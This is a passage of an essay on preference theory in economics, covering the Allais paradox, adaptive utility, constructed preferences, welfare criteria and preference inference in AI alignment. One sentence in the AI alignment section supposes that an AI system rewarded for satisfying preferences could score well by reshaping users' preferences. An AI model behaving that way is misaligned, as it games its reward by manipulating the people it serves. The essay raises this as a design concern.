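Allais thought a reasonable person could choose A, which makes them rich for certain, over B, but choose D over C. Someone who maximises expected utility can't do this. A and B pay the same on balls 12–100, and so do C and D, so those balls should not affect either choice. On balls 1–11, A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D, so the two choices are the same.

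Some philosophers reply that winning nothing with B is a different outcome from winning nothing with D. Someone who chose B would bitterly regret having given up a guaranteed fortune, while someone who chose D would probably have won nothing with the alternative either. If "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" count as separate outcomes, Allais's choices no longer conflict with the theory.

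But standard theories of regret compare what a person won with what the other option would have paid on the same ball. If someone draws ball 11 after choosing B or D, the other option (A or C) would have paid 100 million. The regret is the same in both cases, so these theories predict the same choice in both pairs.

Disappointment works better, because it depends on what the person expected to win. B pays 139 million on average and D only 50 million, so winning nothing is more disappointing with B, which can explain Allais's choices. But then the value of a prize on ball 11 depends on what the other balls pay, and the redescription was supposed to preserve a theory that rules this out.

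The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing Baccelli and Mongin's paper, would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utility function. He allows that it may sometimes be more convenient to define utility over material goods alone and change the rule. With either approach, the economist has to specify how regret or disappointment works before seeing what people choose.

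### A scale that adjusts to what people expect

In theories of adaptive utility, a fixed rule determines how the context changes the utility function. The economist Arthur Robson and co-authors have been developing one such theory since 2001. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare the brain to a voltmeter that measures accurately only within a limited range. If the range is set too high, the needle hardly moves, and if it is set too low, the needle hits the stop.

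In their model, a person perceives outcomes only roughly. A few thresholds divide the possible outcomes into intervals, and the person can tell two outcomes apart only if they fall in different intervals. Otherwise, the person picks at random and is wrong half the time. With one threshold, let q be the probability that an outcome falls below it. The chance of choosing the worse of two outcomes is then

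½q² + ½(1 − q)².

The chance of a mistake is smallest when q = ½, so the best place for the threshold is the median outcome. With N thresholds, the best arrangement makes every interval equally likely, and the chance of a mistake falls to 1/(2(N + 1)). Nine thresholds would reduce it to 5%.

The brain doesn't have to know in advance which outcomes are likely. Robson and Robalino describe a simple rule that moves two thresholds a small step closer together whenever an outcome falls between them. Thresholds gradually gather where outcomes are common and move again if circumstances change.

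Suppose a person has three thresholds, and the utility of an outcome is the number of thresholds below it. If outcomes between 0 and 100 are equally likely, the thresholds settle near 25, 50 and 75. If outcomes later range only from 50 to 100, the thresholds move to about 62.5, 75 and 87.5.

| Outcome | Utility when the range is 0–100 | Utility when the range is 50–100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
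| 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 0 |
| 70 | 2 | 1 |

At first the person always chooses 40 over 10 but can't tell 60 from 70. After the range changes, they always choose 70 over 60 but can't tell 10 from 40. The utilities and the mistakes have both changed, but the person never assigns a lower utility to a larger outcome. So for choices between guaranteed outcomes, we can say that the ranking is stable and only the person's ability to act on it has changed.

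That is less clear for gambles. With very many thresholds, an outcome's utility in the model is the probability of getting something smaller. If the person used these utilities to evaluate gambles, then when the expected range was 0–100 they would prefer a certain 50 (utility 0.5) to an even chance of 0 or 80 (expected utility 0.4). When the range was 50–100, the certain 50 would have a utility of 0 and the gamble 0.3, so they would take the gamble. A fixed utility function can fit both choices if it depends on both the amount and the expected range, but not if it depends on the amount alone.

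So a stable rule amounts to a stable utility function, provided that the person's expectations are one of its inputs. This function could easily be wrong, unlike the one that gives 1 to whatever a person does. An experimenter can change the range of outcomes, wait for people to get used to the new range, and see whether their mistakes change as the rule predicts.

Researchers may also be able to measure this kind of utility directly. Robson and Robalino describe an experiment in which Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) estimated two monkeys' utility functions from their choices between gambles for juice. When the monkeys received unexpected juice, the firing rates of their dopamine neurons closely matched those functions. *Altruism and morality* says there is no evidence that the brain assesses utility, but it relies on a 2010 review that predates this experiment. Still, an experiment on two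 monkeys choosing juice is limited evidence about how people decide whether to give to charity, and a match between firing rates and choices does not prove that the neurons caused the choices.

The theory could explain why people seem to prefer a rising income to a steady one. If a person's income keeps growing, the thresholds lag behind it, so each new payment looks good by the old standard. Robson and Robalino suggest this is one reason bus drivers' pay rises with their years of service, even though long experience seems to do little to improve their work. A similar lag might explain why the taxi drivers Thakral and Tô studied responded more to a good hour late in the shift than to one in the morning.

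Adaptive utility cannot explain the disease problem so easily. Between 0 and 600 people may survive under both wordings, so the rule would give the same scale for both. To predict different choices, it would need a further assumption about how words such as "saved" and "die" change what people expect. People who switch are choosing between a known number of deaths and a gamble, so the model would also need an account of how the scale affects attitudes to risk. They are not consistently preferring fewer survivors to more, and moving the thresholds would not produce that preference.

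## True preferences, constructed preferences and how to tell them apart

Redescribing the outcomes does not explain why people's choices in the disease problem depend on the wording, which leaves two explanations. People may have a true preference, meaning a ranking they hold even when they mistakenly choose against it, and one of the wordings causes some of them to make that mistake. Or they may have no ranking of the two programmes until someone asks, and then form one from whatever the wording brings to mind.

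Which explanation is right matters to anyone who chooses for someone else, such as a doctor or a pension manager. If a patient has a true preference, the doctor can try to find out what it is, but if there is none, even perfect knowledge of the patient's mind might not settle the choice.

### Correcting choices for mistakes

In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. We can reasonably say that these customers would rather pay less and have made a mistake. Because the electricity is identical, we can rank the tariffs by price without asking customers what they prefer.

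Many economists treat other inconsistent choices in the same way. They try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control, and take that as the person's true preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They call it preference purification, a term they take from Daniel Hausman.

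One method for recovering true preferences applies when a doctor must decide for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to survey questions about risky treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then removes the loss aversion and the distorted probabilities. Suppose the patient counted each year of life gained as 1 and each year lost as −2. An operation with an even chance of adding 1.5 years or losing one year is then worth 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.25 to her, so she would refuse it. Without loss aversion it is worth 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, so the doctor operates. This matches her true preference only if her loss aversion was an error and not something she cared about.

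The same difficulty arises with the coffee mugs, which the median seller valued at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. If loss aversion is a mistake, the lower figure is the right one. But someone could equally argue that people don't appreciate a mug until they own it. Infante and colleagues point out that the gap seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the sellers' figure is too high or the choosers' too low.

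They make the same point about an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which workers chose a free snack for the following week. Whatever time the snack would arrive, workers were more likely to choose something unhealthy if the researchers asked them in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. The time of asking is a poor reason to choose a Mars bar for next week, but that doesn't show that the workers truly preferred an apple.

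### The inner rational agent

According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent always knows what it wants, but the shell misinforms it or fails to carry out its decisions. They object that purification works only if people can rank options independently of context, and that nobody has described how this capacity works or shown that it exists. They don't accuse economists of literally believing in the inner agent.

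Psychologists can explain context effects without the concept of a true preference. If shoppers buy more of whatever is on prominent display, it is because the display attracts attention and people give more weight to what they attend to. Calling one way of distributing attention "correct" adds nothing to this explanation.

Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. Infante and colleagues doubt that slow thinking can serve as the inner agent. It probably evolved later, to help when fast thinking runs into difficulty, so we shouldn't assume that it can rank everything by itself.

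They also offer a thought experiment about Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. Joe is given the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and a memory containing every published fact, but his tastes stay the same. He now knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but these facts may still not settle which is better for him. If they don't, he can take whatever is at the front without making any error of reasoning, so the display could still affect his choice after all his errors were removed.

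This improved Joe could decide to be consistent and always take the fruit, but he would be inventing a preference to satisfy a rule. It would be strange to say the ordinary Joe had held that preference all along.

Hausman replied that we can identify some true preferences without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then these facts about the real Joe show that he prefers fruit to cake. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues respond that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. In front of the mirror, he regrets having eaten the cake. But if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria, he would have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit. Counting only the first regret assumes that Joe thinks more clearly in front of the mirror. Asking him which is his true self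 may not help, because his answer could depend on where we ask.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" with Richard Thaler, accepts that in such cases someone has to enquire directly into what is good for people. This is workable, but it replaces the person's preferences with another standard. Sugden objects that Joe's own judgement of what makes him better off depends on the context, so we can't use it to decide which context he should choose in.

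A more promising reply defines a person's true preferences as the ones they would have if we changed their attitudes as little as possible to make them consistent. This makes no claim about psychological processes, so it avoids the inner agent, but there is often more than one smallest change. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A becomes consistent if we reverse any one of these comparisons. Each reversal gives a different ranking, and all three are equally close to the person's original preferences.

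Infante and colleagues have a good case against assuming that a true preference lies behind every inconsistency. They accept that assuming one may be reasonable in a case like the energy tariffs. It may also be reasonable for arithmetic mistakes like the one in Tversky and Kahneman's pair of gambles.

### Preferences made on the spot

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who discovered preference reversals with Sarah Lichtenstein, argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference while answering a question. If so, choosing between two bets and pricing them can produce different preferences, and neither has to be a distortion of the other. Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that the mind improvises beliefs and desires, drawing on its past improvisations, and has no hidden store of them to consult.

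People who construct their preferences can still be quite consistent. Vlaev (*Local Choices*, 2018) argues that people usually reason sensibly within a context but make few connections between contexts. A woman buying a camera can't look up a stored ranking of cameras. She thinks about recommendations, past purchases and the features in front of her, and a different shop might bring different considerations to mind. This would explain why people can pass the GARP test in one session even though their choices in one task often poorly predict their choices in another.

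In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to turn the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price in dollars, and to say whether they would pay it for each of six products. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest numbers offered $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The arbitrary number, or anchor, seemed to set the general level of the students' prices, and they then priced the products sensibly relative to one another.

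Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) used the same procedure and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named the payment they wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise. The effect was weaker and could have been due to chance. Anchors probably influence valuations somewhat, but we shouldn't assume a random number can usually triple what people will pay.

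People may also judge things by comparing them with other things they have recently encountered. *Learning What to Want* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2015) describes an experiment in which people could pay to avoid electric shocks. They paid much more to avoid a medium shock when the other shocks were weak than when the others were strong. If they had relied on a stored judgment of how bad a medium shock is, they would have paid the same in both cases.

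### Learning what to want from past choices

Srivastava and Schrater built a model of how people could make choices without storing any values. A person in the model remembers earlier contexts, which options were available in each, and whether each option was acceptable. An option may have been acceptable for any reason, such as being the nearest.

When the person sees a new menu, it reminds them of earlier contexts with some of the same options, and the more the menus overlap, the more likely they are to remember the context. They then estimate how likely each option is to be acceptable now. For an option x on menu m, the estimate is

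R(x) = Σ<sub>c</sub> A(x,c)·S(x,c)·P(c|m) / Σ<sub>c</sub> S(x,c)·P(c|m).

Here A(x,c) is how often x was acceptable in context c, S(x,c) is how often it was available there, and P(c|m) is the probability that menu m brings context c to mind. So R(x) is a weighted average of how acceptable x has been in the past. The person chooses the option with the highest R.

Srivastava and Schrater apply this to a well-known example by the psychologist Duncan Luce. A diner orders salmon when the choice is salmon or steak, but switches to steak on learning that the restaurant also serves frog legs. Suppose that in plain restaurants he has found salmon acceptable 70% of the time and steak 30%, and that in sophisticated ones the figures are the other way round. The short menu reminds him only of plain restaurants, so he orders salmon. With frog legs on the menu, he thinks of both kinds. If he gives plain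 restaurants a weight of 0.4 and sophisticated ones 0.6, then

R(salmon) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46,

R(steak) = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54.

He now orders steak. The frog legs have reversed his ranking of two other dishes, which violates menu independence, although his memories of both are unchanged.

The model also specifies when a person will behave as if they had a fixed utility function. Srivastava and Schrater prove that three conditions are enough:

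1. The person ranks two options the same way in every context that contained both.
2. These rankings are transitive across contexts.
3. For any two options, the person has seen the first without the second in as many contexts as the second without the first.

When the third condition fails, a person can choose the option that did worse in the only context where they could compare the two. Suppose x and y have appeared together in one context, where the person found x acceptable 60% of the time and y 50%. The person has also met y without x, among poor alternatives, and found it acceptable 90% of the time. If a menu of x and y is twice as likely to remind them of the first context as of the second, R(x) is 0.6 and R(y) is (2 × 0.5 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63, so they choose y. In many economics experiments, participants see all the options equally often, so the third condition holds. Srivastava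 and Schrater suggest this is one reason people can look more consistent in experiments than in ordinary life.

The model has limits. It takes the diner's experience of salmon and steak as given and doesn't explain why he liked salmon better in plain restaurants. It also assumes that people estimate probabilities accurately, so it can't explain Allais's choices. And it implies that someone choosing a route to work for the 2,000th time consults 1,999 memories, which would make familiar choices harder than new ones. Srivastava and Schrater acknowledge that the opposite is true.

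### Testing one view against the other

A diner with fixed preferences could also switch from salmon to steak if he took the frog legs as a sign of a good cook. Srivastava and Schrater propose taking the frog legs off the menu again to tell the difference. A diner who has learned something about the cook should keep ordering steak, while one whose preference depends on the menu should go back to salmon. They cite evidence that experimenters can produce such reversals repeatedly in the same people, which supports their model. But the test works only if the diner knows he is still in the same restaurant. In a new restaurant with a short menu, both kinds of diner would order salmon.

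If people learn what they like from their own choices, rejecting something should make them like it less. Louisa Egan and colleagues seemed to find this in children choosing stickers and monkeys choosing M&Ms. The researchers first found three colours that a monkey seemed to like equally, such as green, red and blue. After choosing green over red, the monkey tended to choose blue over red.

The economist Keith Chen pointed out that a monkey with a fixed ranking, even one based on slight preferences, would also tend to avoid a colour it had rejected. Three colours can be ranked in six ways, and three of those rankings put green above red: green–red–blue, green–blue–red and blue–green–red. Two of these three also put blue above red, so a monkey that has chosen green over red should choose blue over red two-thirds of the time, even if its first choice changed nothing. Egan and colleagues later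 ran experiments in which children and monkeys could not see what they were choosing, so their first choice could not reflect their ranking. The children and monkeys still tended to avoid what they had rejected, which is much better evidence that choosing can change a preference.

Another test is whether people correct themselves. If an inconsistency is a mistake, they should recognise it once they think about it, and agree on the correction. When the statistician Leonard Savage first saw Allais's gambles, he made the choices that contradict expected utility theory, which he had helped to develop. He then rewrote the gambles as a table of lottery tickets, concluded that one of his choices had been an error, and changed it.

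Not everyone reacts like Savage. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer to Allais's problem was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Savage's table was also a new way of framing the gambles, so he may have constructed a second preference rather than uncovered his true one. The case for a true preference would be stronger if people settled on the same answer whichever frame they saw first and whichever argument they heard.

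### Ranking only what choices agree on

An economist who advises the cafeteria has to give advice before this dispute is settled. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts the approaches by which of two principles they rely on. One is that what is good for a person doesn't depend on context, and the other is that people's choices show what is good for them. Since Joe's choices depend on context, the economist can't always satisfy both principles.

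*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) relies on a person's choices only where those choices agree. Roughly, it counts x as better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any context the economist considers admissible. Suppose Joe's cafeteria sells fruit, cake and crackers, and the manager can put either the fruit or the cake at the front.

| Available | Joe's choice with fruit at the front | Joe's choice with cake at the front |
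|---|---|---|
| Fruit, cake, crackers | Fruit | Cake |
| Fruit, cake | Fruit | Cake |
| Fruit, crackers | Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake, crackers | Cake | Cake |

Joe never chooses crackers when he could have fruit or cake, so the rule ranks both above crackers. He sometimes chooses cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, so the rule doesn't rank those two. The manager knows not to replace the fruit with crackers, but doesn't know whether to put the fruit or the cake at the front.

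The rule can't produce a cycle among three options if the person sometimes chooses from all three. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z and z above x. When offered all three, the person could not choose y with x available, z with y available, or x with z available. This would rule out every option, even though the person has to choose one.

The rule can leave large gaps in a person's ranking. Suppose someone wouldn't sell a mug for less than $7.12 but, when choosing between the mug and money, would take any sum above $3.12. The rule ranks the mug above $3 and below $8, but can't rank it against amounts between $3.12 and $7.12. Bernheim is more optimistic, arguing in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that under most useful theories of behaviour, people's choices are consistent enough for the rule to be informative.

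Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to fill some gaps by discarding suspect choices, such as those a person made when they couldn't take in the relevant information. If a pillar hides the fruit whenever the cake is at the front, we can leave out the right-hand column of the table, and fruit becomes better than cake. That seems fair, because Joe didn't know that he could have fruit. It's harder to justify leaving out that column just because Joe paid more attention to the cake, since he paid more attention to the fruit in the other column. The more choices an economist discards, the more this approach resembles purification.

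Thoma (2021) agrees that Sugden has a powerful case against true preferences. In her view, economists who want to measure welfare without paternalism have to rethink why choices should count as a measure of welfare.

### Valuing opportunity instead

In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden proposed judging economic arrangements by what they allow people to choose, whether or not their preferences are coherent, instead of ranking outcomes. Collins, reviewing Sugden's later book in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, writes that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one. This means looking for arrangements that each person could accept from their own point of view, instead of asking what a benevolent planner would want for everyone.

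By this standard, Joe is equally well off with either display, because he can buy fruit or cake at the same prices. The two approaches disagree if the manager stops selling crackers. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, Joe loses nothing, because he never chooses crackers when he can have something else. Sugden would count this as a lost opportunity, since Joe might want crackers one day.

Sugden doesn't have to decide which of Joe's choices are mistakes, but his standard has other problems. It is hard to use for comparing a menu of fruit and cake with a menu of fruit and crackers, since each offers something the other lacks. Under this standard, nothing is wrong when customers pick an expensive energy tariff, as long as they could have picked the cheap one. And some people don't want more opportunities, such as the dictator-game players who paid to avoid deciding whether to share.

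### One record of behaviour, many goals

In the cafeteria, Joe takes whatever is at the front. An observer can't tell from this what he is trying to achieve, because three explanations fit everything he does there. He may want cake but fail to notice it when it is at the back. He may want fruit but give in to temptation when he sees cake. Or he may like taking what is nearest, in which case he makes no mistakes.

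If people can make mistakes, we have to infer their goals and errors together, and many combinations may fit the data. This is an identification problem, meaning that the data can't determine the answer however much of it there is. The revealed-preference test avoids this problem by assuming that people make no mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the problem because some researchers want machines to learn people's goals by watching them. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). They prove that any reward function can fit this behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces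 exactly what the person does.

A more telling example is a woman who takes tea when she could have coffee:

- Tea scores 1, coffee scores 0, and she picks the highest score. She takes tea.
- Tea scores −1, coffee scores 0, and she picks the lowest score. She takes tea.

A machine designed to help her should bring her tea in the first case and coffee in the second. We can construct a second description like this for any person, however complicated their wants and errors, by reversing the sign of every score and having the planner reverse it back. The two descriptions then imply the same behaviour in every possible situation, so we can't tell them apart by watching the person for longer.

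Simplicity can't rule out the second description, in which the woman always gets what she least wants. Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description, and reversing two signs makes the program hardly any longer.

Some of the simplest descriptions of people's preferences are not believable. One is that people always do exactly what they want and never make a mistake, and another is that they want nothing and just behave as they do. Both require little more than a record of behaviour. A sensible description is probably longer, because it also has to specify people's errors, such as how much an arbitrary number changes what someone will pay for wine, and why it has a larger effect on what they will pay for chocolate.

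This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. Their results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right description was the shortest. But the result about reversed signs needs only a language that can express "minus" briefly, as any ordinary one can.

Machines may still be able to learn what people want, but they need some assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour, such as that people usually get what they want when a choice is easy. That assumption settles the tea example. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Joe's case is harder because reasonable people could disagree about whether he makes a mistake in the cafeteria.

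### The dispute in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, often infer those values from human choices. They commonly assume that people choose at random but favour better options, so that the probability of choosing an option with utility U is proportional to e<sup>βU</sup>. Here β measures how reliably people choose the better options. If β is zero, they choose completely at random, and if β is large, they nearly always choose the best option.

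This allows for random errors but not for the systematic effect of the display on Joe's choices. Suppose the cafeteria puts cake at the front on 80% of days and fruit there on the rest, and Joe always takes what is at the front. A machine that ignores the display and assumes that β is 1 will infer that cake is worth ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, more to him than fruit. If the manager then moves the fruit to the front permanently, the machine will predict that Joe still chooses cake on 80% of days, but he will never choose it. Another year of data from the old arrangement would only have reduced the uncertainty in the machine's estimate.

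Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that better models of human error would help but not be enough. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and their reasons for acting, so preferences are not the basic thing to learn. Someone who values both friendship and honesty may have no fixed rate at which they trade one for the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, negotiated by the people it affects. Those standards could require an assistant in Joe's cafeteria to answer his questions honestly and not exploit his habit of taking what is nearest, without anyone having to decide what he truly prefers. But people may also disagree about what makes a good assistant, and their answers may depend on how they are asked.

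AI alignment research seems to rely widely on preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and used preferences as a stand-in. However, they drew their sample from papers that cited at least one of four influential works, most of them about training AI systems on human preferences or feedback, so the sample may exaggerate how much the field depends on preferences.

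If people construct their preferences, an AI system they use every day may change what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give the example of someone who listens to a little music and becomes an obsessed fan after a weekend of YouTube recommendations. A system rewarded for satisfying preferences could do well by making them easier to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran want designers to control how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, so that the changes don't involve manipulation and people endorse them on reflection. But what people endorse on reflection can still depend on context. Joe, for example, endorses one change to his diet in front of the mirror and may endorse another in the cafeteria.

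Some people who work on alignment accept that a utility function describes human behaviour badly, but defend it as an idealisation that may describe what people would want after careful reflection. No machine can fully satisfy someone whose preferences conflict, so little may be lost by approximating those preferences with a consistent ranking. One reason to want consistency is the money pump, a series of trades that each look good to a person with inconsistent preferences but together leave them poorer. Prospect theory predicts people's choices better than a utility function does, but few people would ask a machine to preserve their sensitivity to how options are worded.

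This is a reasonable defence of consistency, but it doesn't determine which consistent ranking the machine should use. The stamp collector can escape the money pump by reversing any one of her three preferences, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over the others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a rational person needs a complete ranking. Someone who can't rank two stamps may be willing to swap either for the other, and could lose money by paying for a series of such swaps. But she can prevent this by refusing any swap that would leave her with something worse than a stamp she has already given up.
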